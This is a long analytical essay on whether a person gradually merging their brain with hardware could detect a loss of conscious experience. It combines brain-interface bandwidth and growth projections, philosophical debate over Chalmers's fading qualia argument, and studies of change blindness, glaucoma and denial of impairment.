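Doubling B doubles the capacity, but doubling the signal strength adds much less. Raising S/N from 15 to 31, for example, raises the logarithm from 4 to 5 and the capacity by a quarter. A faint signal spread over a wide range of frequencies therefore carries more data for the same power than a strong signal in a narrow range. BISC transmits this way and uses 39 picojoules per bit, or about 4 milliwatts in all. One transmitter in the review sent 2.54 billion bits/s through 3 millimetres of beef skin at 1.22 picojoules per bit, or about 3 milliwatts.

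That is already more than the 2.2 billion bits/s estimated for the whole corpus callosum, but the estimate covers only the information in the spikes, whereas electrodes deliver raw voltages. One channel for each of 260 million fibres, sampled as in the example, would produce 12.5 trillion bits/s. Sending it all at 1.22 picojoules per bit would take 15 watts, close to the 20 watts the entire brain uses. To get down to 2.2 billion bits/s, the implant would have to shrink the data about 5,700-fold before transmission. Methods that discard information can do this, though the circuits that run them also produce heat.

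The electronics behind each channel are a bigger obstacle than the radio. At 35 milliwatts for every 10,000 channels, 260 million channels would use 910 watts, about 45 times as much as the brain. Power per channel would have to fall at least a hundredfold, and probably much further, before anyone could put that much hardware inside a head.

Delivering power is also harder at depth. A coil outside the head can deliver between 5% and 60% of its energy to an implant within 5 millimetres. Beyond 15 millimetres, it delivers under 0.1% if the implanted coil is less than 3 millimetres across. Much of the cortex lies inside folds, and the corpus callosum is deeper still.

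Damage from inserting electrodes is another obstacle. The threads that pulled out of Noland Arbaugh's brain showed how easily hardware can come loose from soft tissue. Neuralink has apparently improved this, since by its own account the signal got better in 18 of the next 20 participants. But at the N1's 16 electrodes per thread, 260 million electrodes would need about 16 million threads. A robot that inserted one every second would take 188 days, and each insertion could tear a blood vessel or leave a scar that weakens the recording. Implanting that many electrodes would probably require a different way of delivering them.

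### Extrapolating the growth

*How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades. Channel counts in human implants have grown at a similar rate. The arrays first used in people two decades ago had about 96 channels, and the N1 has 1,024. That is 3.4 doublings, or one every 5.9 years.

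If the doubling time is T, the time needed to grow from one number of channels to another is

T × log₂(target / start)

Going from 1,024 channels to BT's 26 million takes 14.6 doublings, and reaching the callosum's 260 million takes 18. The table shows how many years from now each target would be reached at five growth rates. The last column gives the time between the two targets, during which a link would be wide enough to join two halves of a brain, according to BT, but still narrower than the natural connection.

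| Doubling time | Basis | Years to 26 million | Years to 260 million | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording's trend | 102 | 126 | 23 |
| 5.9 years | human implants since the early arrays | 86 | 106 | 20 |
| 2.3 years | 20,000 channels in a decade | 34 | 41 | 8 |
| 1 year | a million channels in a decade | 15 | 18 | 3.3 |
| 8 months | Neuralink's reported plans | 10 | 12 | 2.2 |

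The third and fourth rows come from a projection cited by Sen and colleagues, in which implants reach 10 billion bits/s within the next decade. They could do this with either 20,000 finely sampled channels or a million coarse ones. The last row relies on bryantmcgill's *2026 Annual Report*, an unverified secondhand account of plans for more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. The plan already appears to be behind schedule, since Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes Neuralink's named product as still having 1,024 electrodes, and the pivotal trial uses the same implant.

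None of these rows deserves much confidence. At one doubling every seven years, the five decades that Stevenson and Kording studied contain only about seven doublings, and the first row assumes that the trend will continue for more than twice that long. They also counted neurons recorded in research experiments, mostly in animals, where devices don't have to last for decades. Nor is one electrode equivalent to one fibre, since some electrodes record several neurons and others record none.

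The table is more useful for showing that the sooner a hybrid stage arrives, the shorter it would be. At the historical rate, the stage between BT's strip and the full callosum would last about 23 years but wouldn't begin until the next century. At one doubling a year, people alive today could reach it, and it would last a little more than three years. Halfway through an area-by-area replacement, 1.2 billion axons would cross the boundary, which is only 2.2 doublings beyond the full callosum. Getting from BT's strip to that point would take 39 years at the historical rate and under four years at Neuralink's reported pace.

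These figures are for reading from the brain. Writing to it is less advanced, with CorTec's 32 channels five doublings behind the N1's 1,024. If both grew at the historical rate, writing would trail reading by 35 years. For several decades, a person might then have hardware that could follow much of their brain's activity but do little to influence it. That stage could be useful for spotting losses, since instruments would collect plenty of data before the hardware took over any important function. The person wouldn't learn from it what thinking partly in hardware was like.

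### Would anyone want more channels?

Someone would have to pay for growth on this scale, and it's unclear whether users would gain enough to justify the expense. In 2024, soon after Arbaugh's record, Musk forecast rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits/s, and perhaps a million within five years, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Going from 8 bits/s to a million takes 17 doublings, and the record rose by half a doubling in roughly the first two years after his forecast.

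Jiang expects substantial early gains and smaller later ones. A better interface can bypass damaged nerves and make fewer mistakes, but the person still has to decide what to do next. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn. Their fingers, reflexes and sense of touch, along with the cube's mechanism, convert each choice into a complicated movement. A radio link could replace the fingers, but the person would choose no faster. Similarly, a few words can convey a lot in conversation because they refer to things both people already know.

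Jiang also suggests that evolution fitted the brain's timing to the body. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms run at similar frequencies, possibly because mammals' muscles work at similar speeds. If so, a brain might not form intentions much faster than the body can carry them out. He adds that better recordings would pick up more unfinished thoughts, such as words a person considered and rejected. The person would then have more to approve or discard, which could slow them down.

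Writing more data into a brain has limits too. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into somebody else. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors, and practice normally produces that fit. He leaves open whether facts and abstract knowledge could be easier to write.

*Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, by mdserruya, makes the argument more bluntly. Bonobos have eyes, ears and hands with about the same capacity as ours, so the difference between the species must lie in how their brains process information, and a perfect implant would still leave a bonobo with a bonobo's mind. This is enough to show that a high-bandwidth link alone doesn't make a mind more capable, but we can learn little from it about such a link to something that thinks, which is what a gradual transition involves. The paper also proposes a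 "parallel substrate" that would develop alongside the host brain, similar to Sotala and Valpola's exocortex. This substrate would need a link to the brain, probably a high-bandwidth one.

Jiang himself gives the strongest reply to all this, which is that researchers have measured the 10 bits/s figure only in people using their natural bodies. Neuralink's cursor record doesn't get around this, because its users mostly control the cursor through the part of the cortex that moves the hand. Paradromics's Connexus implant may provide a better test. The company reports distinct patterns for speech that its participant attempts and speech that she only imagines. If people could imagine sentences much faster than anyone can say them, and a decoder could keep up, then the limit would be partly due to the mouth. The blindfolded cube solver's slow inspection of the puzzle is evidence against a large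 gain.

Even if Jiang is right, his argument is about usable rate, whereas joining hardware to a mind depends on neural information rate. The diminishing returns still matter because they affect funding. Patients who want to type or speak may need a few thousand channels. Restoring natural sight could justify about a million, the number of fibres in an optic nerve. Matching the callosum would take another eight doublings with no obvious medical demand, so healthy people would have to want brain surgery they don't medically need. Growth could stall at around a million channels, leaving implants as excellent tools but not parts of anyone's mind.

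### The scanning route might win

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that implant surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, while healthy people can get most of the benefit from a screen and a keyboard. The eye already takes in data quickly, but making sense of it is slow, so faster input would do little unless the rest of the brain improved too. He sees emulation by scanning as a more plausible path to superhuman intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em* (2016) that the first emulations will come from scanning brains in fine detail. If they are right, the first people to become emulations will not go through a hybrid stage.

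Musk, Sotala and Valpola expect interfaces to develop much further. So does Paradromics, whose chief executive, Matt Angle, calls its Connexus interface "effectively the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI". The company promises direct integration with AI as a later application. Companies that sell implants have an obvious commercial reason to expect this, although they also build them.

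By a crude measure, scanning and brain interfaces have about equally far to go. Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain down to its synapses. A whole brain of 1.2 litres is 1.2 million times larger, which is 20 doublings, against 18 for a reading link the size of the corpus callosum. The doublings are probably easier for scanning, because a laboratory can run more microscopes side by side, preserved tissue doesn't overheat or bleed, and scanning it requires no clinical trial. But emulation requires knowing how each neuron behaves as well as having a map, and recordings from living brains may be one of the best sources for that. Better interfaces might therefore help the scanning route succeed before interfaces have enough bandwidth for a hybrid stage.

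Some people might still prefer gradual coupling even if scanning were available, especially if they wanted to be able to reverse the process. They could remain hybrids for a long time, but people who had already been scanned might work faster and put pressure on them to keep up. How long people stayed partly coupled would therefore depend partly on economic competition.

### Upgrades come in operations

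The growth curve describes the best device available each year. An individual moves along it in jumps, because each new implant requires another operation. For Connexus, surgeons remove a piece of skull, open the membrane beneath, insert the electrodes, and run a lead under the skin to a transceiver in the chest. The operation takes about four hours, according to News Anyway's *Michigan Neurosurgeon Performs First Paradromics Connexus BCI Implant* (2026). Designers want implants to last more than ten years, so few people would choose to repeat the operation often.

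If someone replaces their implant every ten years and capacity doubles every seven, each operation gives them 2.7 times as many channels, which is fairly gradual. If capacity doubles every year, each operation gives them about a thousand times as many. The first operation would take them from a thousand channels to a million, and the second from a million to a billion, which is past both BT's strip and the full callosum. That person would have no period of intermediate coupling, even though the technology had passed through one.

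Surgery may become easier. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports plans for an almost fully automated operation, with threads that pass through the membrane around the brain without removing it. Cheaper and safer operations would let people upgrade in smaller steps, but would also encourage them to upgrade sooner.

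Software offers a better way to keep the steps small. BISC already uses a selectable set of 1,024 of its electrodes, and implants can receive updates by radio. A clinic could install a high-bandwidth link and raise its data rate gradually, waiting months at each setting. The slow pace would then depend on a decision that the people who made it could reverse. A patient who felt well, or a company facing a close competitor, would have reasons to raise the rate early.

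Faster research could shorten the stage further, since a tenfold speed-up would cut the 23 years in the first row of the table to about two. Some parts of the work are hard to speed up, because people need time to learn to use a new link and scarring takes time to develop. In October 2026 Paradromics listed an announcement of four years of stable recording. These must have been years in animals, because its first long-term human participant had had the implant for only four months. Showing that an implant lasts four years takes four years, and if capacity were doubling annually, the newest implant would by then have sixteen times as many channels as the one that had just passed.

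## If experience faded during the transition, could the person tell?

However long partial coupling lasted, it would help only if a loss left some sign while the person could still turn back. A loss of function usually does, but a loss of experience might not. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known argument on the subject, which is meant to show that experience would survive gradual replacement. But he assumes that the person's behaviour never changes, and under that assumption a person whose experience did fade would be unable to say so.

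### Fading qualia

Philosophers use the word qualia for the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or the way a headache hurts. Chalmers argues that a system's qualia depend only on its functional organization, not on what its parts are made of. A description of that organization specifies the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks a neuron-by-neuron description would probably be enough.

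His argument assumes the opposite and tries to derive something unbelievable:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon copy of Chalmers with exactly his functional organization, has no experience.
2. A series of intermediate systems connects Chalmers to Robot. Each contains slightly more silicon than the one before, and all have the same functional organization.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
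4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because swapping a single neuron would then wipe out a rich experience.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. A rational, conscious being whose mind is working properly would not be so wrong.
7. So Robot probably does have experience, and nothing fades.

Chalmers calls the system in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe admires the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing head, just as Chalmers would. But he sees something like faded pink, hears a distant rumble and feels only a twinge, and he has no way of finding this out.

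Chalmers supports premise 4 by pointing out that switching between one neuron and its chip could turn a whole field of experience on and off, and that no known fundamental law contains jumps like that. Integrated information theory complicates his argument because it predicts sudden jumps in experience, though he could reply that this counts against the theory.

The argument depends most on premise 6. Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep, but drowsy people also function worse and don't insist that they are wide awake. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is as good as anyone's. He accepts that Joe is logically possible and argues only that we have good reason not to expect anyone like Joe in the actual world.

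### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, a silicon duplicate might have different experiences from the original. Suppose the duplicate sees blue where Chalmers sees red, and that between them is a series of versions with 10% of his brain replaced, 20%, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so at least two neighbouring versions must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts.

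Suppose that tenth is also built in silicon and installed in his head as a backup, with a switch that selects whether the tissue or the silicon drives the rest of his brain. When someone flips the switch, the apple on his desk looks blue to him instead of red, and flipping it again changes the colour back. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals as before, so he doesn't startle, frown or lose his train of thought. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a person could look straight at such a change and miss it. He uses the same set-up to argue against a total absence of experience, with the colours alternating between vivid and dim.

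Chalmers originally considered the dancing qualia argument stronger than the fading qualia argument, but he now prefers the latter, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025). The dancing argument also doesn't rule out small changes in experience during a slow transition. Chalmers admits that he can't exclude a change from dark red to a slightly darker red through nine intermediate shades, each indistinguishable from the next. Even if the argument succeeds, then, a person's experience could drift by up to about ten unnoticeable steps.

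### Why watching longer would not help

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers applies the fading argument to a gradual transfer. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it, and takes its place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to an outside computer. Devices do this for every neuron, over hours or years. If each one does its job perfectly, he writes, the system need not notice that anything has happened. He thinks the most plausible outcome by far is that full consciousness remains throughout.

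Whether or not he is right about the outcome, perfect devices would make the person's reports useless as evidence about it. Bayes's rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that experience has faded:

odds after = odds before × P(reports if it has faded) / P(reports if it has not)

With exact functional duplicates, the person says the same things whether or not experience fades, so the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. Someone who began with odds of one to four still has those odds after any number of cheerful reports. The 23-year hybrid stage that historical growth rates would allow is then no more informative than a three-year stage. The same is true for relatives and doctors who judge by behaviour.

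Chalmers comes close to saying this himself. He sees no point in performing the switch experiment, because he already knows that he would report a constant shade of red. But he adds that the report would make him even more convinced, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. The report shouldn't convince anyone who had doubts beforehand, since a person whose experience of colour really had changed would say the same thing. The experiment could usefully show that the silicon circuit matched the tissue's function, but it would not settle what the person experienced.

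People would probably find the reports convincing anyway. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded and behave normally, few will seriously think that they lack consciousness. This prediction is plausible, but it would come true whether or not the friends and relatives were still conscious. If people lost interest in the question as uploading became common, they would also become less likely to look for a loss of consciousness.

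Holden Karnofsky tells the same story in the first person, in a passage that Robert Long quotes and analyses in *Digital people*. Karnofsky imagines someone replacing his neurons one by one with digital ones. He reasons that he wouldn't notice his thoughts becoming less vivid, because noticing might lead him to remark on it, and his behaviour can't change if his brain's inputs and outputs stay the same. He then says that his consciousness would not have diminished. Long reconstructs this as a reductio and identifies the premise it needs, that experience and behaviour are unlikely to diverge so radically. Without that premise, Karnofsky has shown only that he couldn't notice a loss of experience, even a total one.

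### Noticing without being able to say so

Noticing a change can mean that the brain registers it and can act on it, which exact duplicates rule out by definition. But it can also mean feeling the change, and perhaps a person could feel the world going dim even though their behaviour stayed the same. John Searle describes this possibility in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Chalmers quotes. As doctors replace a patient's brain with silicon, the patient's field of experience shrinks. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees, the patient wants to cry out, "I'm going blind," but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Eventually the patient's experience shrinks to nothing, while their voice keeps speaking.

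Chalmers replies that the system has no room for these new thoughts. The patient's amazement and wish to cry out must correspond to something happening in the brain, unless they belong to a mind that doesn't depend on it. But the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the surgery. They can't be supporting horror now if the same activity would otherwise have supported the thought "nice basketball game". The silicon can't supply the horror either, since Searle supposes that silicon has no experience. Someone could insist that a person's beliefs depend on the brain's material as well as its activity. Chalmers considers any such rule arbitrary, and it is hard to see why putting silicon next to neurons would turn contented thoughts into terrified ones.

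Even if Searle's scenario is coherent, noticing the loss wouldn't protect the patient. They couldn't press Moravec's button, refuse the next operation or warn anyone else, and their voice would keep consenting to each step. Going back to biological tissue wouldn't let them report the loss afterwards, because memories leave physical traces, and tissue that had received the same signals throughout would hold the same traces as if nothing had gone wrong. A patient who had spent a month silently going blind and then recovered would sincerely say that nothing had happened, so a loss of this kind could be reversible and still never be discovered.

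Searle also considers a case where the silicon gradually paralyses the patient or damages their abilities in some other way. Chalmers sets this case aside because his principle covers only functional duplicates, and such silicon would not be one. For someone who hopes for a warning, though, visible damage is much better than Searle's case where experience fades while behaviour stays normal, because it gives the doctors a reason to stop.

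### Whom the argument can persuade

None of this would be very worrying if Chalmers had shown that a silent loss was extremely unlikely. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that Chalmers hasn't shown this to the people who needed persuading, those who are unsure whether Robot is conscious. They don't take Robot's word that it is, or they would need no argument, and they have no better reason to believe a system that differs from Robot by one neuron. They do believe an ordinary human being, at the other end of the series. Premise 6 works only if they also trust Joe, who is somewhere in between, and they could extend to him either their trust in the human or their distrust of Robot.

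Schwitzgebel also offers an ordinary explanation of how Joe could be so wrong. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that the brain has an introspection module, which determines what the person is experiencing by querying other areas. If surgeons replace the visual area with silicon that produces no experience of red but sends the module the same signal as before, the module will still report red. Similarly, if a device between a person and a red tree turned the red light green, the person would call the tree green, however good their eyesight. Schwitzgebel had already used this kind of reply against dancing qualia in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010).

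If surgeons replaced the module itself, the person might have no concept or memory that would let them notice the difference. Schwitzgebel compares this to missing a slight change in a shade of maroon during a blink. He thinks a person could also miss a much larger change, from red to green, for the same basic reason.

Ned Block raises a related objection to the claim that Joe's mind is working properly. According to Mogensen, Block's objection is that Chalmers infers that nothing is wrong with Joe from the fact that he functions like a healthy person. This assumes that function is all that matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks someone may find a way to repair the argument, because there is obviously something bizarre about Joe.

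Schwitzgebel's objection means that someone who doubted beforehand that silicon could support experience has no good reason to stop doubting just because the transition went smoothly. The objection doesn't make fading likely. Schwitzgebel doesn't reject Chalmers's conclusion, and has argued for a similar one on other grounds.

Mogensen describes how experience could end without anybody being badly mistaken about it. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and the pattern counts as an experience only if it occurs in a brain. As surgeons replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing containing it is a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe still has his vivid experience of the game. He definitely has no other experience, so he never sees faded pink. Mogensen compares this to copying out a sentence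 about bright yellow socks repeatedly, each time with a lighter touch. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes the socks as bright yellow until no sentence is left.

If Mogensen is right, even a person with perfect introspection would find no dimming to report. He assumes that each part of an experience is conscious only as part of the whole, so he denies that someone whose visual areas were replaced first would suffer a distinct loss, such as a period of blindness. Replacing the cortex area by area would require less bandwidth than replacing neurons at random, but on his account it would give no earlier warning.

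His assumption about wholes and parts is controversial, though Chalmers accepts it with some caveats. Those who reject it often prefer theories of local loops like Lamme's. But as Mogensen points out, these theories suggest that people may have experiences they can't report, which also counts against premise 6.

### Parts that are not quite duplicates

The discussion so far has assumed that every replacement is perfect. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material makes sense. Two systems can be more or less alike in what they do. A chip might, for example, respond a millisecond late or let two processes slip slightly out of step. As replacement continues, these differences accumulate inside the person and in their behaviour. He sees no reason to believe that experience would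 be unaffected.

Living cells are also very unlike circuits. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith describes the inside of a cell as a storm of molecules, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. In other remarks, which Long quotes, he adds that neurons respond to blood flow, pass small molecules around and change as their genes switch on and off. A chip that reproduced only the timing of a neuron's firing would leave most of this out.

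Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes a similar case about the brain's functions in general. She notes that colour isn't one of a brain's functions, but a green functional duplicate may still be impossible in practice, because probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. Her examples of activity other than spikes include nitric oxide, which spreads between cells without using synapses, and astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that directly control some behaviour in fruit flies. A neuron also changes itself as it works, in ways that affect its later responses. A replacement that couldn't do this might match the original for a few hundred milliseconds but would fall short in learning and memory.

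Cao says that none of this refutes Chalmers's principle, which concerns only what duplicates would experience if they existed. Chalmers also has a reply to the objection that replacements would be slightly imperfect. Neurons are noisy, so the same operation gives a range of results, and a replacement whose results stay within that range does as well as the neuron can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith answers that this works for one operation at a time, but that small differences compound because a living system is always changing as a result of its own activity.

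Imperfect parts are good news for anyone who hopes to notice a loss, because they leave traces in behaviour, and longer observation can find fainter traces. Suppose that a person's reaction time varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of σ, and that a replacement shifts the average by b. The uncertainty in the average of n trials is about σ/√n. For the shift to be twice as large as the uncertainty, the number of trials must be

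n = (2σ / b)²

If σ is 50 milliseconds and b is 1 millisecond (illustrative numbers), this comes to 10,000 trials, or 100 days at 100 trials a day. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a millisecond would take a million trials, or 27 years at the same rate. For an exact duplicate, b is zero, and no number of trials is enough.

The formula assumes that the person would otherwise have stayed the same. Godfrey-Smith points out that people change with time and experience, so the right comparison is with how this person would have turned out if they had kept their biological brain, which nobody can observe. Switching repeatedly between the tissue and its replacement would avoid much of the problem, but only while the tissue remained.

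A detailed enough simulation might avoid the imperfections. Long notes that Godfrey-Smith allows for one built from scratch that includes the blood, molecules and supporting cells. Cao is less hopeful, because simulating even one interaction between two proteins for under a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Long thinks the full simulation would probably be conscious. He relies on another of Karnofsky's arguments, that if a copy reasons just as he does from the same facts and concludes that it is conscious, he has no rational basis for disagreeing. But the copy would reach that conclusion whether or not it was conscious, so anyone who distrusts Robot has the same reason to distrust the copy.

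Long also finds it hard to see how a person could get from a brain to such a simulation by small steps. If he is right, the most accurate emulations would come from scanning, and people who chose the gradual route would have to accept cruder parts.

### Would a change in behaviour show a loss of experience?

Even if tests find a fault, such as a chip that responds late, this doesn't establish that the person experiences any less. A stiff wrist, for example, makes someone's handwriting worse without affecting their sight.

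The answer depends on why silicon might fail to support experience. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two kinds of biological view. On the first, which he associates with Godfrey-Smith, silicon parts fall short because they don't do everything that living neurons do. That shortcoming could damage both behaviour and experience, so a change in behaviour would be a real but rough warning that experience was fading. On the second, which he associates with Searle, a machine could behave in all the relevant ways and still lack experience because it is made of the wrong material. In that case, a clumsy chip would disrupt behaviour because it worked badly and experience because of its material, and a better chip would fix only the behaviour.

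Godfrey-Smith doesn't say how large the change in experience would be. He grants that small details often matter little, and that a computer might reproduce everything important. He guesses that experience depends on large-scale electrical rhythms as well as on signals between particular cells. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. When they made the smaller object more attractive by stimulating a reward circuit, rhythms in the flies' brains synchronised with its flicker. If such rhythms matter to experience, a recording might show them weakening in a hybrid brain before the person's behaviour changed. But the link between the rhythms and experience is a conjecture, so weaker rhythms wouldn't prove that experience had faded.

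A complaint from the person would seem more telling than a slow reaction, but it could have more than one cause. If someone with a partly artificial visual system says colours have started to look dull, they may have lost some experience, or a faulty part may be weakening the signals on which they base their reports. Engineers would probably respond to either problem by adjusting the hardware until the complaints stopped. This would restore the person's experience of colour if Chalmers is right, but only their reports of bright colours if Searle is right.

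Ordinary maintenance could therefore remove the evidence that imperfect parts provide. The more exactly the parts duplicated the originals, the less the person's behaviour would reveal about their experience, so the crude early stages of a transition would be the most informative. Those stages would also produce the largest number of harmless faults, and engineers would get used to explaining complaints away.

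The table shows what each view implies if the hardware uses ordinary digital chips. The row for integrated information theory combines Koch's claim that such chips can't support consciousness with the assumption that behaviour stays the same.

| View | What exact duplicates would lose | Could anyone notice? | What imperfect parts would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Nothing | There would be nothing to notice | Experience would decline along with function, so complaints and tests would be good evidence |
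| Integrated information theory | All experience by the end, perhaps in sudden steps | Not from behaviour, and nobody can calculate Φ for a brain | Faults would show, but would say little about Φ |
| Biological, because silicon can't do all that living cells do | Exact duplicates would not exist | The question would not arise | Experience might change a little or a lot, and changes in behaviour would give a rough warning |
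| Biological, because silicon is the wrong material | All experience by the end | Nobody else could, and the person could do so only in Searle's silent sense | Faults would show, but repairing them would not bring experience back |

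## Do people notice slow losses of function?

Imperfect replacement parts would change what a person can do, but the change only serves as a warning if somebody notices it. Nobody has lived through a hybrid stage, so the evidence comes from people who lost abilities in other ways and from experiments in which something changed slowly in front of participants.

### Watching a scene change

*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) describes experiments in which volunteers knew that a change was coming. In one, 11 people watched 58 photographs, each of which dissolved over 12 seconds into a version with one object added or removed. They then clicked to show where the change was. Another 13 people saw the same pairs separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and 11 others guessed from a single picture which object the experimenters might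 remove. A second experiment, with 12 people in each group, used 64 photographs in which something changed colour. Nine others saw both sets with no dissolve or blank screen, so each change was instant.

| How the change happened | Found an added or removed object | Found a colour change |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 97% | 92% |
| Across a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
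| Guessing only | 16% | 20% |

The colour result overstates how often people noticed the changes. If people who missed a change still guessed correctly 20% of the time, participants detected only about 14% of the gradual colour changes (original arithmetic). Larger changes were no easier to find.

Simons and colleagues suspect that people expect any visible change to catch their eye, so they don't memorise the starting picture and have nothing to compare the later one with. One volunteer in a pilot study got around this by studying each picture at the start, closing her eyes until the dissolve had finished, and then looking for differences.

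The explanation is plausible but unproven. According to *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, researchers still disagree about how much of an earlier scene people store, and someone could store it without comparing it to the current one. Simons and Rensink (2004) warn that people often draw mistaken conclusions from change blindness. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, add that gradual change blindness has received little research. Noticing a change in a stranger's photograph over twelve seconds is also very different from noticing a change in one's own memory over ten years. Still, the experiments show that people can stare at a large change, search for it, and miss it.

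Moravec's button would help here, because switching between a clump of neurons and its program makes a gradual change sudden. But each press lets the patient compare only the latest clump with its program. A patient could approve thousands of tiny differences, one at a time, without ever comparing the resulting brain with the original.

### Losing colour and losing sight

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) removed colour from most of what people could see. Their 160 volunteers wore virtual reality headsets and looked around filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, with no task to perform. In the last of five 20-second scenes, the colour faded over 5 seconds everywhere except in a circle around the point where the person was looking. Everything outside the circle then stayed grey for 8 seconds.

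30% of people noticed nothing when the circle had a radius of 10 degrees, which covers less than 5% of the visual field. The figure rose to 50% at 17.5 degrees, 65% at 25 degrees and 83% at 32.5 degrees. When the experimenters told the volunteers about the effect and put them back in the scene, they could all see the grey edges. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the change and still couldn't reliably detect it beyond about 37.5 degrees.

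These volunteers answered questions only after the scene ended, so some may have briefly noticed the grey and forgotten it. People may also judge their own vision better when asked directly. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, asked volunteers to judge colours at the edge of view and say how confident they were. The volunteers judged poorly but largely knew it. Familiarity may help too, judging by the title of a conference poster by Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*. This is mildly encouraging for hybrids, since people know their own minds better than they know a filmed rehearsal.

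Over longer periods, the visual system also adjusts what looks normal. A yellow pigment filters light at the centre of the eye, and there is much less of it a few degrees away. Webster, Halen and colleagues (2010), in *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery*, found that colours looked much more alike in the two places than the filtering predicted. They suggest that the light-sensitive cells slowly adjust their sensitivity to the average light they receive. The same kind of adjustment would hide a slow fading of colour. The lens of the eye yellows with age, for example, and many people realise how much only after a surgeon has replaced one lens and they can compare their eyes.

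Glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys the optic nerve, is a closer match for a slow transition because the loss is real and takes years. For *How Does Glaucoma Look?* (2013), Crabb, Smith and colleagues interviewed 50 patients with an average age of 70 and damage in both eyes. They showed each patient six versions of an outdoor scene and asked which came closest to how the disease affected their sight. Thirteen patients (26%) chose the unaltered picture and said they were unaware of any loss. Twenty-seven chose blurred patches, eight chose a scene with objects missing, and two chose a tunnel with blurred edges. Nobody chose the black patches or black tunnel that leaflets usually show.

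The unaware patients had milder damage on average, but some patients with similar damage gave different answers. Because the sample was small, the true share of unaware patients could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 40%. The study probably understates how often people miss the disease, because all 50 were hospital patients whose doctors had already told them they had it. They also had to judge the pictures with their damaged eyes.

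People don't notice the missing areas because the brain doesn't represent them as gaps. It may extend the surrounding pattern across them, much as photo-editing software covers a deleted object with background. Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, propose instead that the scene appears to close up around the missing part. They simulated this with image-resizing software and found that a large loss was barely visible in natural scenes, even when the simulated eyes moved. Either way, people who check their own vision see a complete picture. If an artificial part did the same for memory, someone might recall a day with no obvious gap and not know which events were missing.

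### When the brain stops checking

Even sudden losses can go unnoticed. Some people who become blind after damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain insist that they can see, and blame poor lighting when they walk into furniture. Others, usually after a stroke in the right hemisphere, deny that their left arm is paralysed and may claim to have just raised it. Doctors disagree about how common this denial is, partly because they ask different questions at different times after the stroke. It often fades within days or weeks, though the paralysis may last.

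The most likely explanation is that the damage also affects the systems that compare what a person intended with what happened. Without an error signal from those systems, the person has no reason to think the arm stayed still. Paralysis alone can't explain the denial, because many people with equally severe paralysis know about it, but emotional defence and general confusion may contribute. The split-brain patient TJ's mistaken explanations had a related cause. Somebody with faulty artificial parts might well resemble these patients more than Chalmers's clear-headed Joe.

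Dementia develops slowly, and it often impairs the ability to judge the decline. Many people with Alzheimer's disease underestimate their memory problems. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the patient's ratings of their own abilities with a relative's ratings, though an exhausted relative may rate the patient too harshly. One proposed cause is that patients forget their recent failures, so they still judge themselves by how they used to be. On this account, unlike the volunteers watching the photographs, they have a baseline but can't update their view of the present. Some people in the early stages, however, notice lapses and worry about them before tests find anything wrong.

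A gradual transition could go wrong in the same way if hardware replaced the brain's error-monitoring areas early. Replacing those areas last would make the person more likely to recognise problems elsewhere. This order would help less if monitoring is spread across most of the brain, which it may partly be.

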